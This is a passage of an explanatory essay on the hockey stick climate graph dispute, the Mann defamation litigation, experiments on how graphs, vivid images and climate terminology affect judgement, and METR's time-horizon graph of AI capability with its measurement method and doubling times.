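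In the real data, 15 of the 70 North American sites accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the leading component. All 15 were stands of bristlecone and foxtail pines high in the mountains of the western United States. These trees had grown faster than local warming could explain, possibly because extra carbon dioxide in the air fertilised them. If so, their growth is a poor measure of temperature during the period used for calibration.

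Mann and colleagues had discussed this problem in 1999. They compared the component with trees from the northern edge of the North American forest, found that the two diverged in the nineteenth century, and subtracted the difference as a correction. They also reported that the curve back to 1000 failed its tests without the component, and wrote that relying on it "demands circumspection". Nothing in the IPCC summary showed that four centuries of the shaft depended on one group of trees.

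McIntyre and McKitrick also argued that the earliest part of the 1998 curve, which begins in 1400, was no better than noise. The team had judged it by a score called the reduction of error. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the calibration average every year scores 0. The early part scored 0.51, and the team treated anything above 0 as significant. In the critics' simulations, one random series in a hundred scored 0.59 or more, so they did not consider 0.51 significant. They also calculated the squared correlation with the thermometer readings, a more familiar measure. It was only 0.02, and they complained that the team had never published it.

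The method tended to produce hockey stick shapes even from noise, and the tree-ring data from the pines, whose reliability was in doubt, happened to have that shape. The IPCC had presented the resulting graph to governments around the world.

### How much the curve moved

The simulations show that the method was biased, but they don't show that the real pattern was noise. With the biased method, the leading component of the random series typically accounted for 13 per cent of the variation, and for more than 23 per cent in only one case in a hundred, while the leading component of the real tree rings accounted for 38 per cent. The trees therefore shared a pattern that chance doesn't explain, though carbon dioxide could have caused it as easily as warmth.

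Mann answered the centring argument in *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), published on RealClimate, the blog he had founded with Gavin Schmidt and others. He argued that normal centring only moves the bristlecone pattern from the first component to the fourth, and that a standard rule for how many components to keep would still include it. The calibration then gives the pattern weight because it follows the thermometer readings. His critics agreed that it came fourth, but stressed that it then accounted for less than 8 per cent of the variation. If both sides are right, the centring matters less than whether the pines are a good guide to temperature.

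Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, found fault with both sides. He confirmed the bias, but McIntyre and McKitrick had not adjusted the series to vary by equal amounts, as is usual, and this reduced the influence of the same fifteen pine sites. In the leading component, the twentieth century stood out by 1.6 standard deviations with the Mann team's method, 0.3 with the critics' method and 0.8 with the usual one. He also found an error in the critics' simulations of the reduction-of-error score. Correcting it lowered the threshold for significance from about 0.6 back to about 0, so the score of 0.51 was significant. The correction did not affect the squared correlation of 0.02.

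In a 2007 paper, Wahl and Ammann recalculated the curve back to 1400 with different ways of centring, without principal components, and without some of the disputed records. They found that the early fifteenth century should be 0.05 to 0.10°C warmer than Mann and colleagues had estimated, and little else changed. Temperatures rose by about 0.6°C in the twentieth century, so the correction was at most a sixth of that rise. They did not test the centuries before 1400, where the curve depends most on the pines.

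Meanwhile, two committees of the House of Representatives had asked for their own reviews. One of these reviews was the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), written by a panel of twelve scientists and statisticians. The panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It called the same claim for the past thousand years only "plausible". It had even less confidence in the Mann team's claims about the 1990s and 1998, because few proxy records can pick out a single decade or year. The panel advised against the team's method of centring the data but judged that it had little effect on the hemispheric average.

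The panel also looked at whether the shaft was too straight. In a chapter on statistics, the National Research Council explains that reconstructed temperatures vary less than real ones did, so comparing them with raw thermometer readings is risky. The full report from the National Academy of Sciences describes newer reconstructions, which suggested that natural swings over the past one or two thousand years might have been about twice as large as earlier estimates. In the 1999 curve, the average temperatures of the centuries before 1900 differ by at most 0.17°C. Doubling that gives 0.34°C, which would make the shaft visibly less straight but is still well short of 0.6°C.

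Both camps welcomed the panel's findings. RealClimate (2006) quoted the panel's statement that later evidence supported the basic conclusion. Climate Audit's *NAS Panel #2* (2006) quoted the panel's advice to avoid "strip-bark" trees, which have lost part of their bark and include many of the pines. It also predicted trouble for at least seven other studies that had used these trees.

The statistician Edward Wegman and two colleagues published the other committee's review a few weeks later. They agreed with McIntyre and McKitrick about the centring and added that climatologists who studied the distant past worked too closely with each other and too little with statisticians. They did not calculate how the temperature curve would look with correct centring, so they could not show whether the error mattered. A journal later retracted a paper based on the review's analysis of who worked with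 whom, because the paper contained plagiarism.

Wegman's point about close collaboration deserves an answer. McIntyre and McKitrick (2006), in *Submission to NAS Panel on Millennial Paleoclimate Reconstructions*, complained that the studies that supposedly confirmed the hockey stick shared authors and proxies with it. Graphs that use data from the same pines are not fully independent evidence.

Later work has largely answered this objection. In 2017 PAGES 2k, an international project, published a collection of 692 proxy records from 648 places, including corals, ice cores and lake sediments as well as trees. In 2019 its researchers applied seven statistical methods to records from the collection. All seven gave similar results, which showed that the world had warmed faster in the late twentieth century than at any earlier time in the past two thousand years. The IPCC used this curve in its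 2021 report, again in the first figure of the Summary for Policymakers. It stated with high confidence that the Earth's surface had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in at least 2,000 years.

Some statisticians remained doubtful about the long shaft. McShane and Wyner (2011), in *A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies*, argued that the few records that go back to the year 1000 predict temperature only weakly. When a regression has weak predictors, its estimates stay close to the average, so a flat line may reflect a lack of information more than a steady climate. They still found recent decades warm compared with many of the thousand-year histories their model produced.

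McIntyre and McKitrick were right about the centring and had good reason to worry about the pines, and the IPCC was too confident about 1998. Temperatures along the shaft varied more, and are less certain, than the graph's name suggests. But none of these problems removed the blade, because thermometers had recorded the recent warming it shows. Researchers with far more data have since reached much the same conclusion about how unusual that warming is.

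### Letters, stolen emails and a lawsuit

Mann defended the hockey stick graph in July 2003 before a Senate committee led by James Inhofe, who has called global warming a "hoax". In June 2005 Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House energy committee, wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes demanding their data, computer code and details of their funding. Scientific societies protested that this looked like an attempt to intimidate researchers. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, also objected and asked the National Research Council for its review, while Barton asked Wegman for his.

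The critics' complaint about openness was reasonable. McIntyre found the centring step only by reading the team's computer code, and the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006) says that better access to data would increase confidence in such reconstructions. But in science, requests for access normally come from other researchers, not in a letter from a committee that can issue subpoenas.

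In November 2009, somebody stole more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen. Walsh (2010) notes in *Before Climategate* that sceptics paid particular attention to messages about the hockey stick, in which scientists seemed to privately doubt methods they defended in public.

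The most notorious email concerned a different graph. Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote in 1999 that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperature estimates from some tree rings, which fell after about 1960 while thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones cut off those years and joined the thermometer readings to the tree-ring data in a single line. A British inquiry in 2010 found no dishonesty in the unit's scientists, but called the graph misleading because it came without an explanation of how the data had been cut and joined. The hockey stick graph was clearer on this point because Mann and colleagues had drawn the two kinds of data as separate lines.

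Fortune (2024) reports that Penn State, where Mann then worked, and other bodies investigated him and found no misuse of data. In 2012 the blogger Rand Simberg nevertheless accused him of having "molested and tortured data" and compared him to Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of sexually abusing children. Mark Steyn repeated the comparison on the website of *National Review*, a conservative magazine, and called the graph fraudulent. Mann sued both men and their publishers for defamation.

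The case took more than eleven years to reach a verdict. In 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to stop it, but Justice Samuel Alito dissented. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*, he thought the case raised questions at "the very heart" of free speech, and he doubted that jurors with intense feelings about climate change should decide such a technical matter. The publishers won in 2021 without a trial, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026).

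In February 2024 a jury in Washington found that Simberg and Steyn had defamed Mann. It awarded him $1 from each in compensation, plus $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn as punishment. Axios' *Climate scientist wins defamation case against conservative writers* (2024) reports that Mann called the verdict a victory for truth and scientists. Steyn's manager said the single dollar showed that Mann had suffered no actual injury.

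The judge, Alfred Irving, cut the $1 million award to $5,000 in March 2025. He also ordered Mann to pay about $530,000 of *National Review*'s legal fees and about $477,000 to Simberg and his publisher. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that Mann therefore owed more than $1 million. The judge also penalised Mann because his lawyers had shown the jury a chart that put one of his losses at $9.7 million, when the correct figure was $112,000. He found that Mann "knowingly participated in the falsehood" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Mann denied that he or his lawyers had done anything wrong and appealed against the smaller award. In January 2026 the judge refused to reconsider the penalty and set it at about $28,000.

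Mann (2025), in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation*, stresses that the jury's finding still stands. The jury only had to decide whether two writers had made false and defamatory accusations, not how warm the twelfth century was, so neither the verdict nor the penalties that followed are evidence about the graph.

### One graph for all the evidence

McIntyre called the hockey stick a promotion for the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty in which rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted the treaty in December 1997, four months before the first version of the graph appeared, so the dates do not support the idea that the graph produced the treaty.

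Governments largely kept to their earlier positions when deciding whether to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits. In March 2001, two months after the IPCC presented the graph to governments, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify. The European Union and Japan ratified in 2002. The graph may have made some European voters care more about the climate, but it is hard to name a law or a target that would have been different without it.

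It is equally hard to show that the attacks on the graph changed policy. A month after the email theft, the Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty, but the main countries had long disagreed about who should cut emissions and by how much.

The graph's effect on the argument itself is easier to see. According to *Scientific American*, its opponents hoped that if they could "take down Mann", the rest of the IPCC's conclusions would fall too. One reader of McIntyre's blog wrote that the curve was "just about the whole foundation" of the case that humans cause global warming. Anyone who believed that would naturally think a mistake in a principal component could refute the whole case.

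The case that people are warming the climate has always rested on evidence other than the hockey stick. Physicists know how carbon dioxide traps heat, thermometers show the warming directly, and models reproduce it only when they include greenhouse gases. The National Research Council's panel wrote that reconstructions of past temperature "are not the primary evidence" for human-caused warming. If the Middle Ages had been as warm as today, the cause could have been the sun or a lull in volcanic eruptions, and carbon dioxide would still trap heat. Large temperature swings in the past might even be bad news, because they could mean that the climate reacts strongly to small disturbances.

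Supporters of the graph encouraged the same confusion. *Scientific American* wrote that it "shows the drastic influence of humans", and the Penn State press release *Iconic graph at center of climate debate* describes human responsibility for the warming as the researchers' conclusion. The graph shows only temperatures, although Mann and colleagues had examined causes in their 1998 paper. People who had learned from the graph that humans were to blame had no other reason to give when someone said it was wrong.

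Mann said in the same press release that dozens of similar reconstructions existed, "and still the Hockey Stick remains the iconic graph". Twenty-seven years after Mann published the graph, Thompson (2026) still used it to introduce him in *Michael E. Mann*, a June 2026 interview about attacks on American science.

The IPCC included no such curve in its 2007 Summary for Policymakers. It brought one back in 2021, alongside a second graph that compares the warming since 1850 with model simulations run with and without human influence.

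## Experiments on whether pictures and names change judgement

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) compared people's reactions to two graphs of a warming climate other than the hockey stick. Both showed winters in an invented town.

Grace Liu had the idea as a student at Princeton University in New Jersey. She learned from interviews and old newspapers that people used to skate on the local lake every winter, but the ice is now rarely thick enough. The environmental news site Grist reports that Princeton's winters have warmed by about 4°F (2.2°C) since 1970. Residents had noticed that they skated less but did not necessarily connect this with the climate.

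### Winter temperatures or a frozen lake

The researchers told participants about "Townsville", a town with cold winters where people skate on the lake during the holidays. One group then saw a graph of the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019. The other group saw a graph of only whether the lake had frozen each winter. According to the team's post *Informing the Boiling Frog*, they generated the two sets of data with matching correlations, so that the trend was equally strong in both. Everyone then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

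The average rating was 7.5 in the group that saw the lake graph and 6.6 in the group that saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Psychologists often divide such a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to compare experiments that used different scales. They call the result *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With 799 participants, Liu and colleagues estimated a *d* of 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 times in 100.

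The difference also appeared with real records from five lakes, and when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures to make the warming obvious. The team ran several more versions, with over 2,000 participants in all, according to PreventionWeb's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*. Oddly, people who had seen only the lake graph thought the temperature had risen more than people who had seen the temperatures did.

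The researchers think the lake graph makes people see a sudden shift. They asked about 400 people whether they noticed a point where the pattern changed. In the lake group 73 per cent did, compared with 56 per cent in the temperature group. Those in the lake group who noticed a change also agreed more closely about the year it happened. In both groups, people who noticed a change rated the impact higher.

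This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because people who already thought the town was badly affected may have been more inclined to report a shift. The researchers accept that emotion, or the ease of reading a simple graph, could also play a part. The two graphs also differ in subject as well as form, since everyone had just read about the skating but only one group's graph showed it disappearing. A cleaner test would mark each winter as warm or cold and leave out the lake.

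*Tipping points ahead?* tested written messages about climate change. People who read that the change would be nonlinear thought abrupt shifts more likely than people who read that it would be steady (*d* = 0.54). The researchers asked about this mainly to check that participants had understood the messages, so the answers may show comprehension more than alarm.

Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion" because their data changed gradually. But ice on a real lake can disappear fairly abruptly during steady warming. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below 0°C, and individual winters vary around the long-term average with a standard deviation of 1°C.

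| Long-term average winter temperature | Share of winters in which the lake freezes |
|---|---|
| −2°C | 98% |
| −1°C | 84% |
| 0°C | 50% |
| 1°C | 16% |
| 2°C | 2% |

Each row is one degree warmer than the last, but the share of frozen winters falls by 14 percentage points in each of the first and last steps and by 34 in each of the two middle steps, so a skater in this town would be right to say that things changed quickly.

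Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no graphs can convey urgency but usually lose some of the data's complexity and richness. Rachit Dubey, one of the experimenters, denied that the graphs were a trick, saying "we are not hoodwinking people", since both graphs show the same trend. He is right about the graphs in the experiment, but only because the invented temperatures crossed the freezing point. If a colder town's winters warmed from −12°C to −8°C, its lake would still freeze every year and the yes-or-no graph would show no change. Someone who wants a striking yes-or-no graph therefore needs a threshold that the data cross, and can choose one that exaggerates the change. Scientists made a similar choice when they drew the edge of the ozone hole at 220 DU.

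### Climate stripes

Dubey also said his results explained why "climate stripes" are so popular. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, published the graph in 2018. It has one vertical stripe for each year since 1850, blue for cold years and red for warm ones, usually without dates or temperatures. People have printed it on kitchenware and sports kit and projected it onto famous buildings, so it is probably the closest thing to a new climate icon since the hockey stick.

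*Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first reported test of the climate stripes' effects. The researchers randomly assigned 315 British adults to three groups. One group saw the usual blue and red stripes, another saw the same data in yellow and purple, and the third saw no graph. The researchers asked how dangerous climate change was, what people would do about it and how they would divide government money between health, crime and the environment.

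The stripes did not make people think climate change was more dangerous. People who saw the blue and red version gave the environment 27 per cent of the imaginary budget, compared with 28 per cent for people who saw no graph. Colour affected how much people trusted the graph, although the choice of colours has nothing to do with the graph's accuracy. The blue and red stripes scored 5.7 out of 10 for trust, and the yellow and purple ones scored 4.4.

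People who saw stripes were also slightly less willing to take actions such as flying less or voting for a party with a climate policy, averaging 5.7 out of 10, against 6.2 for people who saw no graph. Dawson and colleagues suggest that the stripes may have made people feel helpless. However, the unadjusted difference is statistically significant only in a test for a decrease alone, and the researchers had expected an increase. The difference was clearer after they adjusted for people's worldviews and anxieties, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone stops using stripes because of it.

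On average, participants thought the world had warmed by 6.8°C since 1850, when the true figure is a little over 1°C. Among people who had never seen stripes before, those who saw them in the experiment guessed 7.5°C and those who did not guessed 5.9°C, so seeing the stripes increased the error. In a second experiment, with another 315 people, Dawson and colleagues compared plain stripes with a version that had dates and a temperature scale. About half of the people who saw the labelled version gave a roughly correct answer, compared with a quarter of those who saw plain stripes. Those who saw the labelled version also found it more helpful, but were no more worried.

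In that experiment, people who overestimated past warming were slightly more willing to act, but the link was weak and did not appear in the first experiment. It would not be a good reason for campaigners to mislead people by leaving the labels off. Doing so would put being effective ahead of being honest, a choice Stephen Schneider described.

The results of the lake and stripes experiments are compatible. Townsville was imaginary, so participants had only the graph to judge by, whereas the British adults in the stripes experiments had been hearing about climate change for decades. The stripes experiments were also only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so they could easily have missed a small one.

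### What vividness does

Psychologists had tried for decades to show that vivid messages persuade people better than dull ones. In these experiments, one group might read a case history and another statistics, or one might see a photograph and the other only text. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes their conclusion before taking up the question again.

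Taylor and Thompson later helped explain why so many people believe that vivid messages are more persuasive. In two experiments published in 1988, they and their colleagues found that people judged a vivid message more persuasive than a dull one, even though it did not change their attitudes any more. If this is common, people who remember a famous picture may overestimate how much it persuaded everyone else.

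Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments, which had 7,575 participants in total. They found that vividness improved people's attitudes towards a message's recommendation by 0.31 standard deviations and strengthened their intentions to act on it by 0.39. These are small to medium effects, close in size to the one in the lake experiment.

The true effects are probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed a few extreme results, the effects shrank by almost half, to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. They describe the findings as unchanged because both effects were still statistically significant. They also left out 30 of the 57 eligible articles, because they could not get the full text or the articles lacked the necessary figures. Some of the omitted studies reported no significant effect and gave no averages, so the missing results were probably weaker than the rest. The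 small studies that remained tended to find large effects, a common sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. A statistical test for this narrowly missed significance, so it does little to rule the problem out.

The results also vary widely around the average. Three of the experiments, all by Blondé and Girandola themselves, compared a scientific diagram with a photograph in messages meant to frighten people about a health risk. The photograph did better by about half a standard deviation in the two smaller experiments, but made no difference in the largest, which had 142 students. In another experiment, by Frey and Eagly in 1993, people who heard a vivid editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract one. Frey and Eagly thought the colourful details had distracted listeners from the argument.

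Vividness also improved attitudes more when the message was about something pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was about something unpleasant. This suggests that vividness helps less in warnings of danger. Students made up most of the samples, and about half of the experiments were about advertising, so it is hard to say how well the averages apply to voters or to environmental risks.

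People can notice and remember a picture without changing their beliefs. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may remember it for weeks. He may decide to stop if it makes him think of his own cough, but he may go on feeling safe if it reminds him of his grandfather, who smoked until he was ninety. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) proposes that vividness brings more thoughts to mind, and that the result depends on whether those thoughts favour the message. On this account, attitudes don't change when favourable and unfavourable thoughts balance.

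Because the theory can explain why vividness sometimes helps, sometimes harms and often does nothing, it is hard to refute unless researchers record people's thoughts as well as their attitudes. The few experiments that did so give it some support. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects on attitudes where people had more positive thoughts about the message, but only six experiments had counted positive thoughts. The total number of thoughts made no difference.

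Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, as the availability heuristic would predict. But in a 1986 experiment, photographs influenced both what people remembered and what they concluded, and the change in memory did not account for the change in conclusions.

### Frightening pictures

Campaigners often choose pictures that frighten people. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people responded to such pictures of climate change and to climate icons. Frightening images attracted attention well but were generally poor at getting people personally involved. They could make climate change seem important while leaving people feeling less able to do anything about it. People engaged more with non-threatening images that related to their everyday emotions and concerns.

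People who feel that nothing they do will help have little reason to act, however frightened they are. This may be why a picture of a spray can worked well beside the ozone hole, since any household could stop buying spray cans. A picture of a stranded polar bear suggests no such action. *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) discusses polar bears and the hockey stick as icons that can put audiences off as well as draw them in.

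In both stripes experiments, however, the people who felt most afraid, sad or angry about rising temperatures were also the most willing to act. That may only mean that people who care about the climate both worry and act. The finding is still compatible with O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's results, because worrying about something for years is different from having just seen an upsetting photograph.

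### "Global warming" or "climate change"

Names are easier to test than pictures because an experimenter can change a word and keep everything else the same. In 2002 the strategist Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming".

Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, first looked at which term think tanks preferred. On their websites, 9 of 12 conservative think tanks used "global warming" on more pages, while 10 of 14 liberal ones used "climate change" on more. So most of the conservative think tanks were not following Luntz's advice. The researchers then asked 2,267 Americans whether they believed that "global warming" or "climate change" was happening, choosing the term at random for each person.

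| Respondents | Believe in "global warming" | Believe in "climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% |

Republicans account for most of the difference. The gap between the parties was 42.9 percentage points with "global warming" and 26.2 with "climate change", so a newspaper could have reported a deep divide or a moderate one depending on which wording it used. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that any cold spell seems to contradict "global warming", whereas "climate change" is consistent with all kinds of weather. "Global warming" also makes people think more of human causes, which many conservatives doubted.

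But the experiment changed more than the name. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change" more than "global warming"* (2020) points out that one version asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up" and the other whether it had been "changing". Someone who thinks that temperatures rise and fall naturally could say yes to "changing" and no to "going up" without contradiction. Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from the change of verb rather than the change of name.

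Later results are mixed. Alistair Soutter and René Mõttus repeated the experiment with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, following a plan they had published in advance. The Psychologist reports that 88.8 per cent believed in "climate change" and 88.0 per cent in "global warming", with no significant difference even among conservatives. But when researchers asked Americans in 2016 whether one or the other was "really happening", Republicans' answers differed by about 9 percentage points depending on the term. In a 2021 telephone survey of 30 European countries, slightly more people believed in "climate change" than in "global warming", but the term did not affect how worried they were.

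The label can therefore affect whether some people say the problem exists, at least in the United States, but the effect varies and may have weakened. The Psychologist suggests that people hold their opinions more firmly once a subject has become political, so wording influences them less.

### Crisis, emergency and boiling

Some activists and newspapers have replaced both terms with stronger ones such as "climate crisis". Grist reports that an early test in the journal *Climatic Change* found that neither "climate crisis" nor "climate emergency" affected people's emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help.

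Larger experiments gave similar results. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) tested ten terms, from "greenhouse effect" to "global boiling", on 6,132 people. The first experiment covered 63 countries and the second repeated it in the United States. The terms made no difference to how willing people were to act, whatever their age, education or politics. With so many participants, this is good evidence that any effect is very small.

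For *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra surveyed 5,137 Americans and found that the new term "climate justice" generally aroused the least concern among Democrats, Republicans and independents. People who did not know a term were less likely to express concern or support a policy. The researchers wrote in The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) that they found no evidence that "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" made people feel more urgency than the familiar terms did.

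Danielle Goldwert told Canada's National Observer (2024) that compelling stories and concrete information about consequences and solutions might work better than new terminology. That is a reasonable guess, but her experiments compared only terms. *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), on the law blog Legal Planet, argues that word choice matters even if it does not explicitly inspire action. Word choice may, for example, show readers how seriously a newspaper takes the subject, an effect that none of these experiments measured.

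We can't learn much about the name "ozone hole" from these results, because the experimenters gave a new label to a problem that almost everyone had already heard of and had an opinion about. In 1985 hardly anyone outside atmospheric science knew about ozone loss over Antarctica, so the name gave people their first idea of it. The label "climate emergency" also lacks the kind of familiar comparison that Ungar saw in the ozone shield. It conveys how bad the problem is but doesn't help people understand how it works.

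### Naming heat waves and hurricanes

In July 2022 the city of Seville in southern Spain tried naming a heat wave, as weather services do with storms, and called it Zoe. It was the first named heat wave in the world. People usually find the danger of heat hard to picture, and the organisers hoped they would take more notice of a heat wave with a name.

Researchers then surveyed about 2,000 people in the region and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. About 6 per cent, roughly 120 people, could recall the name without help. Those who did reported taking more precautions against the heat and thought better of the local government's response.

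The survey cannot show that the name protected them, because nobody decided at random who would hear about Zoe. People who follow weather warnings closely are more likely both to remember a name and to stay out of the sun, and they would probably have stayed out of the sun even if the heat wave had no name. A better test would be to name heat waves in some randomly chosen cities but not in others, then compare hospital admissions.

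Kiju Jung and colleagues made a much more famous claim in 2014, that hurricanes with feminine names had killed more Americans than equally destructive ones with masculine names. They analysed 92 storms that struck the United States since 1950. According to their model, changing a severe hurricane's name from Charley to Eloise could nearly triple the number of deaths. They thought people expected a storm with a woman's name to be gentler and so took fewer precautions. In their experiments, volunteers did rate an imaginary Hurricane Alexander as riskier than an imaginary Hurricane Alexandra.

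Critics quickly noticed that older storms could have been deadlier for reasons unrelated to their names. Atlantic hurricanes had only women's names from 1953 to 1978, and men's names came into use in 1979. Forecasts and warnings improved over the same decades. For example, suppose that 40 early storms, all with women's names, killed an average of 30 people each, and 50 later storms, half of them with men's names, killed 16 each. The storms with women's names would then average about 25 deaths and those with men's names 16, even though the names had no effect.

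Jung and colleagues replied that they had rated how feminine each name was, so they could also compare storms within the early period. Their claim was also about severe storms rather than the average across all storms. But this left less evidence, because few storms are severe and a handful of them cause most of the deaths. Jung and colleagues had left out the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey, because they would have distorted the model. When the statisticians Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson later analysed the same storms in 1,728 reasonable ways, very few gave a statistically significant result.

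The experiments with imaginary storms do not have this problem, since the researchers assigned the names at random. They suggest that a name can influence people's guesses about a storm when they have little other information. But people in the path of a real hurricane also have forecasts, evacuation orders and neighbours boarding up their windows. The claim that hurricanes with female names are deadlier spread much further than the evidence justified, perhaps because the idea is itself so vivid.

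### From a questionnaire to a vote

Most of these experiments ask people for their opinions within minutes of showing them a picture or a word, but some effects may fade by the next day and others may take time to appear. In a 1980 mock trial, psychologists told some jurors that the defendant had spilled guacamole on a white carpet and gave others a plainer version of the same evidence. The vivid details made little difference at first but influenced judgements two days later, when the jurors had to rely on memory.

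The experiments also make every participant pay attention. Dawson and colleagues kept the stripes on the screen for at least 20 seconds before participants could go on. Outside the laboratory, most people never look at a graph of global temperature, and an icon's main effect may be to get people to look at it or editors to print it. An experiment in which both groups have to read the material would miss this effect.

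If a small effect did last, it could still matter in a close vote. Suppose 48 per cent of voters support a ban, and a picture shifts the opinion of each voter who sees it towards the ban by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect that remained in the vividness experiments after extreme results were excluded. If opinions follow a bell curve and every voter sees the picture, support rises to about 56 per cent and the ban passes. If only one voter in ten sees it, support stays below 49 per cent and the ban fails, so the laboratory estimates can't predict the result on their own.

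People who say they are willing to act may not do it. In Goldwert and colleagues' first experiment, 74 per cent of participants were willing to take climate action, yet the researchers note that most people do not do what is needed. Politicians also have to consider costs, party loyalties and what other countries will accept. The imaginary budget in the stripes experiments came closest to a political decision, but the participants did not have to answer to taxpayers. No experiment has given half the delegates at a treaty conference a map and the other half a table of figures.

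## The time-horizon graph as a candidate icon for AI

AI's closest equivalent to the hockey stick graph is a graph by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. Each point is an AI system, plotted by its release date and its time horizon. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour. The points climb steeply from left to right.

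METR published the first version of the graph in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to do many tasks that take people a month. The paper's original title ended in "Long Tasks", and the team later added "Software". *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, complained that people on social media had applied the result to tasks in general, which the paper did not do.

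### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest include looking up a fact, and longer ones include debugging code or training a small AI model. Each task has a clear result that a computer can check.

Next, METR pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that hosts the graph. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so if one programmer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of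 the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

An AI system then tries each task six times. It usually completes the short tasks and fails the long ones, and METR fits a curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. METR therefore takes the time horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

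Suppose a system has a time horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than 60 minutes, so the difference between the logarithms is −2. Multiplying by −0.6 gives 1.2, and exp(1.2) is about 3.32. Adding 1 gives 4.32, and the chance of success is 1 divided by 4.32, or about 23 per cent. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
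|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A system with a one-hour horizon would fail one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes but complete about one in seven that take a whole working day.

These figures are averages over many tasks, so a 50 per cent success rate can include tasks the model always completes and others it always fails. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. METR found that, of the tasks of roughly that length, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

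### How fast the line rises

In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems (METR 2026). The doubling time now depends on which tasks and years one uses.

| Systems released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

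The top right figure uses the old estimates for the earliest systems, because METR did not test them again.

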